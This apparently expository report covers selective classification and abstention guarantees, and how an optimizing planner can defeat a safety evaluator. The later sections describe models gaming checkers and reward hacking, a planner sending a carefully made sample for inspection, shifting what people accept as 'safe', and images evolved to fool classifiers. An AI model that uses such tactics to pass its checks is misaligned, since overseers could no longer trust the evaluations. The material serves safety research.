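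A single model usually shows none of this. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how language models settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, without the deliberation that people would bring to it. In 2023, for instance, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depict "sex acts". The paper also describes models forcing borderline cases into a definite category, which hides the fact that they are borderline. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. An evaluator that did the same would answer "yes" when the right answer was "cannot say".

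Some of the lost doubt may be recoverable. When Misra and Rayz told a language model of that time that a living room was at 70 degrees, it gave the conclusion that the room was cool a score of 0.93 and the conclusion that it was warm 0.90. A one-word answer would have hidden this ambiguity. But the model also gave "hot" 0.71, so the scores are a rough guide at best. A panel of models can also reveal the ambiguity if its members settle on different meanings. However, the five models that He and colleagues tested all tended towards broad readings by default. If the judges on a panel share a broad reading of what to approve, they all enlarge the acceptance region, and there is no disagreement to reveal it.

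## How does a classifier decide when to abstain, and what is it guaranteed?

Since the 1950s, when C. K. Chow worked on character recognition, researchers have studied when a classifier should decline to answer. Most of their rules are of two kinds. One kind estimates how likely an answer is to be right and abstains if the estimate is too low. The other keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and abstains if any two of them disagree about the answer. Both kinds come with mathematical guarantees, which rest on different assumptions.

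### Coverage and selective risk

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The predictor f assigns an answer to every case x. The selection rule g(x) is 1 if the classifier should output that answer and 0 if it should abstain. If the question is whether x is a burrito, f(x) is "yes" or "no", and the evaluator's verdict v(x) is f(x) when g(x) = 1 and "cannot say" when g(x) = 0.

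Two numbers describe how well the pair works. Let X be a random case, Y its correct answer, and ℓ a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With E for the average over the source of cases,

coverage: φ = E[g(X)]

selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) × g(X)] / φ.

Coverage is the share of cases a classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A classifier that always abstains makes no errors but has no coverage, so designers have to trade one off against the other.

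Selective risk weights a wrong "no" and a wrong "yes" equally. For a planner, a wrong "yes" matters far more, so its designers should also measure the error rate among "yes" answers alone.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs c. If the predictor's answer on x has probability p(x) of being right, giving it costs 1 − p(x) on average. The classifier should therefore answer only if 1 − p(x) ≤ c, which means

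p(x) ≥ 1 − c.

Under Chow's rule with c = 0.1, the classifier answers when it is at least 90 percent likely to be right. If there are only two possible answers and c is 0.5 or more, it never abstains, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least one half.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, a classifier has a 0.99 probability of being right on each of 800, 0.8 on each of another 150, and 0.55 on each of the last 50. The table gives the expected results of three policies, with the total cost for three values of c.

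| Policy | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Cost, c = 0.1 | Cost, c = 0.3 | Cost, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only the 0.99 cases | 80% | 8 | 1% | 28 | 68 | 108 |
| Answer the 0.99 and 0.8 cases | 95% | 38 | 4% | 43 | 53 | 63 |
| Answer everything | 100% | 60.5 | about 6% | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |

The policy with the lowest loss changes from the top row to the middle row and then to the bottom row as the penalty for abstaining increases, which is what the rule predicts.

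The same reasoning works when some mistakes are worse than others. If a wrong "yes" has loss L, the evaluator should say "yes" rather than abstain only if p(x) ≥ 1 − c/L. If saying "yes" to a poisonous burrito is a million times worse than abstaining, the threshold is 0.999999, and few probability estimates are accurate to six decimal places.

It can also be difficult to assign a loss to an abstention. A designer can instead set a maximum selective risk and ask for the most coverage, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the least risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three versions of the problem have optimal solutions of the same form. The classifier answers the cases with the lowest expected loss, abstains on those with the highest, and if necessary chooses at random among cases exactly at the threshold. With a maximum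 risk of 2 percent in the example, it would answer all 800 of the safest cases and about 44 of the next 150, chosen at random.

By abstaining, a classifier can get below the Bayes error rate, which is the lowest error rate possible for a classifier that must answer every case with the information available. If the probabilities in the example are the best that anyone could get from that information, the Bayes error rate is about 6 percent, yet the selective classifier reaches 1 percent. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, worked out how often a classifier must abstain to do this when the two classes form overlapping bell curves. A classifier that always answers needs a certain distance between the curves to reach a very low error rate. With abstention, anything over half that distance is enough, and the share of abstentions shrinks towards zero as the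 target error rate does. So a classifier can be highly reliable without abstaining often, at least when the cases follow a distribution this regular.

### From a score to a guarantee

Nobody knows the true p(x), so designers substitute a score. The last layer of a neural network classifier gives each possible answer a number, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used the largest softmax value as a measure of confidence. This value only has to rank the cases well, and doesn't have to be a correct probability.

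Geifman and El-Yaniv's method uses labelled cases set aside from training. It tries a confidence threshold, counts the errors among the cases above it, and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for an unlucky sample. If the bound is above the target, the method raises the threshold. Otherwise it lowers the threshold so the classifier answers more cases. After a few rounds, the selective risk, which is the true error rate on the cases the classifier answers, is below the final bound with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that got about 6.5 percent of images wrong when it answered all of them. With a target of 1 percent and δ = 0.001, it answered 79 percent of new test images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong.

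The number of labelled cases limits how tight such a bound can be. For a single fixed threshold with no errors among n accepted cases, the bound b satisfies (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, b is about 0.7 percent. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most one in a billion at the same δ would take nearly seven billion labelled cases accepted without an error. Such testing therefore cannot rule out the rare false acceptances that matter most to a planner.

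How well the score ranks cases determines how much coverage is possible at a given risk. In the example of 1,000 cases, the predictor is right on about 940, so a perfect ranking would put those first and allow about 94 percent coverage with no errors. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) attribute the gap between actual performance and this ideal to five sources: cases whose right answer is inherently uncertain, a model too weak for the task, a poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data.

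They also show the limits of calibration, a popular remedy that adjusts scores so that, for example, answers with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. If the adjustment preserves the order of the cases, the same 800 are ranked highest, so accuracy at 80 percent coverage stays the same. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, a common calibration method made the scores better calibrated but barely improved the choice of which cases to answer. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does change the order, helped most. Calibration still matters to a designer who applies Chow's rule with a fixed c, because a threshold of 0.9 doesn't correspond to a 90 percent chance of being right if the scores are inflated.

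Conformal prediction is another way to get a guarantee. It outputs a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses it to obtain error guarantees for classifiers that abstain. Ndaoud and colleagues point out that the basic guarantee for such sets does not carry over to the sets with only one answer. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 cases get the set {yes, no}, which always contains the right answer, and the other 500 get a single answer, which is wrong 50 times. The sets contain the right answer 95 percent of the time, but the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of the cases it decides. Researchers are still extending these guarantees. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bounds several quantities together, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's method bounds the selective risk for a single target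 chosen in advance.

### Abstaining unless every hypothesis agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a classifier could avoid errors altogether. Their rule starts with a set of hypotheses and discards each one that misclassifies any training example. As in the KWIK framework, the classifier answers a new case only if all the remaining hypotheses agree. If the original set contained the true concept and all the labels were correct, the true concept is never discarded, so every answer the classifier gives is correct.

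In Yudkowsky's guessing game, for example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to the category. Four hypotheses fit these numbers: "odd", "odd from 3 to 19", "prime from 3 to 19" and "only these four".

| Number | Odd | Odd from 3 to 19 | Prime from 3 to 19 | Only these four | Verdict with all four | Verdict without the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | no | cannot say | yes |
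| 9 | yes | yes | no | no | cannot say | cannot say |
| 21 | yes | no | no | no | cannot say | cannot say |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | no | no |

With all four hypotheses, the classifier accepts only the four numbers it has already seen. Without "only these four", it also accepts 7, 11 and 17. The designer's choice of hypotheses, not the unanimity rule, therefore determines how narrow the concept is. A single very narrow hypothesis is enough to keep the classifier from accepting any new burrito.

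Chow's rule can accept 7 even though the narrow hypothesis excludes it. If a designer gives "only these four" a 1 percent chance of being true, then 7 has a 99 percent chance of belonging, and a classifier with c = 0.1 accepts it. When c = 0, Chow's rule is the same as the unanimity rule, provided that every surviving hypothesis has a probability above zero.

No other rule that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. Suppose another rule answers "yes" for 7 while the hypothesis "only these four" is still possible. If that hypothesis is true, the answer is wrong. The same argument applies to any case on which two surviving hypotheses disagree.

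How many cases the classifier can answer depends on the number of hypotheses, |F|, and the number of training examples, m. For a finite set of hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, coverage is at least 99.3 percent. If there are a million hypotheses, the formula gives a lower bound above zero only after about 700,000 examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that no general bound can be much better.

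Most useful classifiers choose from infinitely many hypotheses, so coverage can fall to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener give the example of two arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight line between them as the true boundary. However many points on the arcs the classifier has seen, a slightly tilted line can cut off any new point without misclassifying an old one. Some of the lines that fit the old points therefore disagree about every new point, and the classifier always abstains. With easier data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, coverage can be high. A computer can check for disagreement without listing every line. It adds the new case to the training data as a "yes" and checks whether a straight boundary still fits, then does the same with a "no". If both fit, it abstains.

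### Low confidence and unfamiliarity

Researchers distinguish ambiguity rejection, which is abstaining because the possible answers are too close, from novelty rejection, which is abstaining because the case is unlike the training data. Borderline cases of a vague concept mostly call for ambiguity rejection. For example, a burrito in a bowl is a familiar dish, but whether it counts as a burrito is doubtful. Cases in which a concept's usual features no longer occur together call for novelty rejection, because training data rarely include them. A burrito that a machine has assembled molecule by molecule is such a case, but a classifier may be confident about it because it has a tortilla, beans and the right shape.

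Softmax confidence measures only ambiguity among the available answers. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must divide its confidence between them whatever the picture contains. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that such a classifier may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the picture has a feature that separates cats from dogs. They tested 14 image networks on a range of unfamiliar images. When they set the confidence threshold to keep 95 percent of ordinary images, more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones also passed, on average.

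For one common type of network, confidence can increase with distance from the data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows this for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that moves far enough in almost any direction ends up staying in one region, where the gap between the scores of different answers grows in proportion to the distance. With two answers, a gap of 2 gives a softmax confidence of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help, because some distant input exceeds any threshold below 1. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to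 images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. But Hein and colleagues also found noise images that received high confidence, and reduced the problem by training networks to give low confidence on noise.

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys ways to estimate novelty separately. One is to model how common different inputs were in the training data and abstain on rare ones. Another is to train a model to draw a boundary around the training data. A third uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it, and which should rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. Designers can also measure how far an input lies from the training examples using a network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final scores.

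Li and colleagues found serious weaknesses in several methods for spotting unfamiliar images. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance measure on the network's features separated the dogs from the familiar images with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training had not rewarded the network for learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Models that estimate how common an input is were no better in principle, and some became worse at spotting unfamiliar images as they fitted the familiar ones more closely.

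As an alternative, they tried adding an "anything else" category. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the "anything else" category, but not hamsters and mice. A designer who trains "cannot say" as a third category should expect the same difficulty with unfamiliar cases, in addition to the doubts about whether borderline cases form a category at all.

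An evaluator needs both signals, and a short calculation shows how to combine them. Suppose cases come from a familiar source and an unfamiliar one, and that a case like x arises from them with frequencies p_in(x) and p_out(x). Let r(x) be the probability of an error on x if it is a familiar case, let c be the cost of abstaining on a familiar case, and let b be the cost of answering an unfamiliar one. Answering costs p_in(x) × r(x) + p_out(x) × b, while abstaining costs p_in(x) × c. Dividing by p_in(x) gives the rule: answer if

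r(x) + b × p_out(x) / p_in(x) ≤ c.

Chow's rule is the special case in which b = 0. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives an optimal rule that likewise compares confidence with a ratio of frequencies. The difficulty is p_out, because Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that no method can reliably learn the optimal rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the unfamiliar cases. Their method also uses an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. Designers may have such a mixture for photographs from a new camera, but they are unlikely to have one for everything a powerful planner might invent.

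*CORE* (2026) splits a network's features into a part that carries its confidence and a remainder that indicates whether the case belongs with the training data, then scores each part separately. This may keep one signal from obscuring the other, but it can't supply features the network never learned.

### What the guarantees assume

Guarantees on selective risk hold only if future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, the same limit that Taylor noted for bounds on average error. When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted images, and on cancer scans from a different hospital system, the classifiers fell further short of the ideal ranking, so abstaining no longer left them with the easy cases. This happened even though nobody had chosen the images to cause errors. Because a planner chooses its cases, a bound calculated from ordinary burritos does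 not cover the burrito it selects.

The unanimity rule needs new cases to resemble the training cases only for its coverage. Its guarantee of zero errors holds for any case, wherever it comes from, as long as the true concept is among the hypotheses and the labels are right. Both conditions are hard to meet. If the person in the guessing game had "odd from 3 to 19, except 7" in mind, the three broader hypotheses would all fit the examples and include 7, so the classifier would wrongly answer "yes" for 7. If none of the hypotheses about burritos depends on whether ricin is present, they all accept a burrito that contains it. The cat-and-dog classifier has the same problem, because "neither" is not one of its possible answers.

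A single wrong label can also discard the true concept. If the concept is "odd from 3 to 19" and the person mistakenly says 15 doesn't belong, only the hypotheses about primes and about the four listed numbers survive, and the classifier then rejects 9 instead of abstaining. For a vague concept, the hypotheses would have to include every admissible sharpening. Labels for clear cases discard none of these, since all sharpenings agree on clear cases, but a yes-or-no label for a borderline case discards some. This is another reason to train an evaluator on clear cases only.

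*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the requirement that the true concept be in the set. It shows that, under certain technical conditions, a classifier that may abstain can still match the best hypothesis in the set, and that it abstains on a smaller share of cases as the training data grow. But if the best hypothesis accepts ricin burritos, a classifier that matches it will too.

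## How can search defeat an evaluator that abstains?

A planner picks a single outcome from thousands or billions. If outcomes that the evaluator wrongly accepts can outscore sound ones, a long enough search will almost certainly pick a wrongly accepted outcome, however rare they are.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if their estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with options that all have a true value of zero. The estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and are as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of three is too high by about 0.85 on average, and the highest of thirty by about 2.

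*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse concerns the estimate, and an inflated estimate doesn't make the choice a bad one. If all the options are worth the same, choosing any of them loses nothing. Errors do harm when they change which option wins and the options differ in value. In a correction to their original simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. An option far better than the others wins despite the errors.

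Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with an expectation formed beforehand. Suppose burritos of all kinds usually score about 8, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected score is

8 + (estimate − 8) × 2² / (2² + e²),

where e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Take a kitchen burrito with an estimate of 10 and e = 0.5, and a burrito assembled molecule by molecule with an estimate of 14 and e = 4. Their corrected scores are 9.9 and 9.2, so the kitchen burrito wins. But if the designers wrongly think that e is 1 for the molecular burrito, its corrected score is 12.8 and the planner builds the machine.

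These corrections can work well where past cases resemble new ones. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that one such correction reduced bias more than existing methods in evaluations at Meta Platforms, even when the data violated some of its assumptions. Correction is harder when a planner searches widely, because the planner will tend to find the options whose errors the designers have underestimated.

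### Selecting among accepted outcomes

An evaluator that abstains removes many doubtful outcomes before the planner compares scores, but the planner can still select one of the errors that remain. Suppose 1 in 1,000 accepted outcomes is a false acceptance. Suppose also that sound outcomes score uniformly from 0 to 1, and false acceptances score uniformly from 0 to 2. False acceptances might well score higher, because a real burrito needs safe ingredients, which take time and money to get, and a fake one doesn't.

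The planner draws N accepted outcomes and keeps the one with the highest score. Half of the false acceptances score above 1, where no sound outcome can beat them, so each draw has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing one of these. The probability that the winner is a false acceptance is therefore at least

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ᴺ.

The true figure is higher, by at most 0.05 percentage points, because a false acceptance that scores below 1 sometimes wins too. The table compares this case with two others in which the evaluator makes just as many mistakes.

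| N | False acceptances score 0 to 2 | They score 0 to 1 | They score 0 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 100 | at least 4.9% | 0.1% | under 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | at least 39% | 0.1% | under 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | at least 99.3% | 0.1% | under 0.00001% |

If false acceptances have no scoring advantage, the planner is no more likely to pick one than if it chose at random. If they have a disadvantage, more search makes the result safer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version of this for language models that generate many answers and submit one. A random pick among accepted answers has their average accuracy, but as the number of answers N grows, the accuracy of a top-score pick approaches that of answers at the very top of the score range. In the first case in the table, only 1 in 2,000 outcomes that score below 1 is false, but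 all outcomes that score above 1 are false.

A more cautious evaluator delays the failure. When 1 accepted outcome in 1,000 is false, the winner becomes more likely false than sound after about 1,400 draws. If 1 in 10 were false, this would happen after only 14. Abstention thus allows about a hundred times as much search in this example, which may be plenty for a weak planner but far too little for a strong one. Another option is to limit the search.

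*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a training experiment. It compares a weak grader, which agreed with a reference panel on 76 to 82 percent of judgments, with a strong one, which agreed on 92 percent. The model trained against the weak grader peaked at step 200, while the one trained against the strong grader was still improving at the end. Even so, throughout training, the panel rejected some of what the strong grader newly credited.

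The share of false acceptances also depends on what the planner proposes. Suppose an evaluator accepts every safe burrito and one in a million unsafe ones. In an ordinary kitchen, where nearly every burrito is safe, false acceptances are extremely rare. But if a planner tries arrangements of atoms and only one in a billion is a safe burrito, the evaluator accepts about a thousand unsafe burritos for every safe one. A random pick among the accepted outcomes would then almost certainly be unsafe, even if unsafe outcomes scored no higher than safe ones.

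Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this effect in language models that write programs and retry until one passes a set of tests. Retrying doesn't make a wrong program less likely to pass, so accuracy reaches a ceiling no matter how many attempts are allowed. When they counted the harm from wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

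### Settling at the edge

A planner can exploit small errors near the edge of the acceptance region if its score rises toward that edge. According to Arbital, the optimum of such a search is often "a very unnatural instance of X, or not an X at all".

Suppose the evaluator accepts burritos up to three days old, and older ones are cheaper, so the planner always chooses the oldest that passes. If the evaluator can misjudge a burrito's age by up to half a day, it may accept one that is three and a half days old. With enough burritos to choose from, the planner will choose one like this nearly every time.

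The problem gets worse when the evaluator sets many limits. A planner that saves money on every ingredient may produce a burrito that is as old, as salty and as cold as the evaluator allows. Each property is barely acceptable on its own, but few people have eaten a burrito that combined all three, so perhaps nobody knows whether the combination is safe. An evaluator that checks each property separately would not abstain.

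An answer at the edge is therefore a reason to check the evaluator. *Natural optima occur in the middle* (2015) suggests that an optimum at an extreme point may come from an unrealistic aspect of the model. A reader replied that many problems with answers at the boundary are too boring for anyone to remember as optimization problems. The reader has a point, and we should expect edge solutions from this proposal. The score u(x) covers things like price and leaves the concept to the evaluator, so nothing in u(x) favors typical burritos.

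### Finding a confident mistake

An evaluator can also be wrong about outcomes that are nowhere near borderline. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a case from training in which language models were supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Many instead listed the label of each example, and the automatic checker accepted this because it only tested whether the labels were correct. These answers fully met the checker's standard even though they completely failed the task.

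Moya and colleagues analyse what happens when training keeps rewarding whatever a fixed checker accepts. Let p be the share of answers the checker accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during training while q rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The reward rises by more than half, but the share of right answers falls from 45 to 40 percent. Accepted errors can also grow faster as their share increases, because they contribute to the direction of training in proportion to that share.

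The checker's records can't show whether it has accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues compare a world in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong, while the checker gives the same verdicts in both. The complete training record is then identical in both worlds, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell them apart, even with more verdicts from the same checker. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers with a more reliable source, which in their experiments reduced accepted errors while increasing correct answers. For the burrito planner, an audit could be a laboratory test of burritos that the evaluator has approved.

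A fixed evaluator may also get worse as planners improve. Iyengar compared 17 language models on programming problems, using thorough tests to find wrong programs that had passed simpler ones. The simpler tests accepted 1.5 percent of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Perhaps the stronger model's wrong programs failed only on unusual inputs. An error rate measured with a weak planner can be far too low for a strong one.

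Polling several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for right answers and from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for wrong ones. But on hard science questions, extra calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

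*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behaviour, sets a stricter condition for a checker that guides training or approves actions. A search must not be able to reach any input that the checker scores wrongly. A false acceptance is harmless if no plan available to the planner leads to it. The survey reports that researchers have hardly studied how far a robot can optimize against a learned checker before the score stops tracking the task.

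### Changing the evidence or the concept

A planner may be able to change what reaches the evaluator. Suppose the planner controls a kitchen that sends one burrito from each batch for inspection. The planner can make that burrito carefully and the others cheaply. The evaluator judges the sample correctly, so improving its judgment of burritos won't solve the problem. The designers would have to choose the sample themselves, at random, after the planner had finished the batch.

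A planner can also change how people use the concept. Suppose the evaluator follows current usage and abstains on burritos served in bowls. If bowls are cheaper, the planner can gain by advertising them as burritos until customers stop objecting. The evaluator will then correctly treat them as clear cases. Changes in meaning are common and usually harmless, and few people would mind this one, but it would be more worrying if a planner changed what people accept as "safe" or "voluntary" because the old standard was expensive to meet. An evaluator could stick to usage as of a fixed date, but it would also preserve any mistakes that people later corrected.

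The change can also happen slowly, through the evaluator's own training data. An evaluator might accept burritos up to 5 percent older than the oldest one recorded as a clear case, and add the accepted burritos to its records each month. If the planner always picks the oldest burrito allowed, a limit of three days grows to 5.4 days within a year, although no single month's increase looks alarming. *No Free Checker* notes that training a robot against a checker changes the data the checker later receives, and that the checker's original calibration stops holding.

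### Exploiting the price of abstention

If the planner is banned from choosing outcomes on which the evaluator abstains, a "cannot say" is as useless to it as a "no". If abstention only carries a penalty, a "cannot say" is better than a "no", so the planner has a reason to make bad outcomes hard to judge. Suppose a molecular burrito contains an unsafe additive and scores 14, while a kitchen burrito scores 10. The evaluator rejects the molecular burrito when given a list of ingredients and abstains without one. If the penalty for abstention is 3, the planner can remove the list and get 11 points, one more than for the kitchen burrito. A penalty above 4 removes the incentive in this case, but another bad outcome might score 20 and require a penalty above 10.

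Asking a person when the evaluator abstains creates a similar incentive if the person is easier to satisfy than the evaluator. The planner then gains by changing a plan the evaluator would reject so that it goes to the person instead, and by choosing outcomes the person is likely to misjudge.

The incentive to abstain can also go wrong when designers train the evaluator. One common rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this rule, the evaluator does best by answering only when its probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is about 82 percent for λ = 4.5. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that, under certain conditions, a model trained step by step on this rule drifts towards abstaining on everything.

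Their explanation starts with a model that answers nearly every question and loses points on average. Training makes the model less likely to answer any question, easy or hard. As answers become rare, the reward gives the model less information about which questions it should have answered. Designers usually add a second term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but this pull fades at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress. Within ten training steps, models in experiments stopped answering questions they could still solve.

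Che and colleagues also found an error more dangerous than too much abstention. Once answers are rare, a popular method that rescales rewards within groups of attempts treats every penalty as if λ were 1. The threshold falls from 82 to 50 percent, so training encourages answers the designers meant to discourage. They solve this by having the model always report its confidence, rewarding accurate reports, and applying the threshold only when the model is in use.

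Other researchers adjust the reward for abstaining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a fixed reward for stopping, which designers can tune to control how often the model stops. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) notes that models that search for information tend towards "lazy refusal", because refusing takes less work than a long search. It therefore gives a smaller reward for refusing questions that the model could probably have answered.

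### What a wider margin closes

A wider safety margin works best against a planner that chooses options just inside the evaluator's limit. If the evaluator's estimates of age are off by at most half a day, lowering the limit from three days to two and a half ensures that no accepted burrito is more than three days old.

If the errors have no fixed maximum, the necessary margin grows with the number of candidates searched. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a day. The largest underestimate is about 0.8 days on average among 10 burritos, 1.6 among 1,000 and 2.4 among a million. To allow for these errors, the designers would have to lower the limit to 2.2, 1.4 and 0.6 days. The margin grows slowly, but with a million candidates the evaluator accepts only very fresh burritos.

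A margin can stop the slow drift in the evaluator's records. If the evaluator accepts only burritos at least 5 percent younger than the oldest clear case on record, its age limit can't gradually rise. A margin doesn't stop a planner from finding a case that the evaluator confidently misjudges, and it doesn't help against a specially prepared sample, because that sample may be perfect.

If the designers penalize "cannot say" instead of forbidding it, adding a margin of certainty that the evaluator must meet before answering "yes" or "no" can lead to worse plans. The margin reduces wrong acceptances, but it also reduces rejections. Some bad outcomes move from "no" to "cannot say", and the planner can then choose them if their scores are high enough to outweigh the penalty.

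### Maximising clarity itself

If a designer tries to keep the planner away from the edge by telling it to maximise the clarity score c(x), the optimizer's curse acts directly on the evaluator. The curse is strongest when the true values lie close together, and thousands of kitchen burritos are about equally clear. Small differences in c(x) among them mostly reflect errors or irrelevant details.

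Suppose the evaluator gives kitchen burritos clarity scores from 0.97 to 0.995, and gives 0.9999 to one strange object in a million. A planner that maximises clarity picks the strange object as soon as the search finds it, so it is exposed to the evaluator's largest overestimate anywhere. If the planner instead maximises u(x) among outcomes that score above 0.97, it picks the strange object only if that object is also cheap or quick to make, and it is exposed to errors near the threshold.

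How risky it is to choose the top-scored answer depends on the evaluator. Iyengar tested this with Weaver, which combines many imperfect checkers into one score. On mathematics problems with 4 to 64 candidate answers, the top-scored answer was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for answers selected by language-model judges. On science questions, it was right only about 43 percent of the time, less than with a single call to one judge. Nobody had optimized the candidates to raise the score, so a planner that did optimize them could do worse.

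A designer could stop rewarding clarity beyond a threshold, so that a score of 0.9999 gets no more reward than one of 0.97. This removes the incentive to find the strangest high-scoring object, provided that the planner can't gain by making a "yes" more probable, as it did in Arbital's cauldron example. It also brings back the problem at the edge, so the designer would still need a margin. Some critics reject any design in which a planner optimizes for an evaluator's verdicts.

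### Images that fooled classifiers

Early experiments with image classifiers show what maximising an evaluator's confidence can produce. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used AlexNet, which sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and LeNet, a smaller network that read handwritten digits. They changed images at random, kept the changes that raised a network's confidence in some class, and repeated this for many generations. They had hoped to get recognisable pictures.

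Within 50 generations, evolutionary search produced images that looked like static, but LeNet classified them as digits with 99.99 percent confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with images built pixel by pixel. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence was only about 22 percent, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99 percent. A second method, which produced regular patterns, reached a median of 88 percent after 5,000 generations, about the same as real photographs. A confidence threshold that rejected the patterns would therefore have rejected photographs too.

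Many of the patterns contained something typical of their class without showing a member of it. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Some repeated a feature many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The same method produced recognisable objects when people, rather than a network, chose which images to keep, and AlexNet often classified these sensibly. The method could therefore find images that suited both people and the network, but searching for high confidence mostly produced images without a recognisable object.

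Nguyen and colleagues tried two defenses against fooling images. First, they retrained the networks with a new class for these images, then searched again. This did not help LeNet even after 15 rounds. With AlexNet, one round reduced the network's median confidence in new fooling images from 88 to 12 percent, perhaps because fooling images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Second, they required images to fool three different networks on average. The search still reached at least 90 percent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

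Hein and colleagues later tested stronger training. They trained some networks to give low confidence on random noise. They trained others to do the same on noise images that had first been altered, within a limit, to raise the network's confidence as far as possible. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10 percent.

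| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs altered to cause mistakes | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

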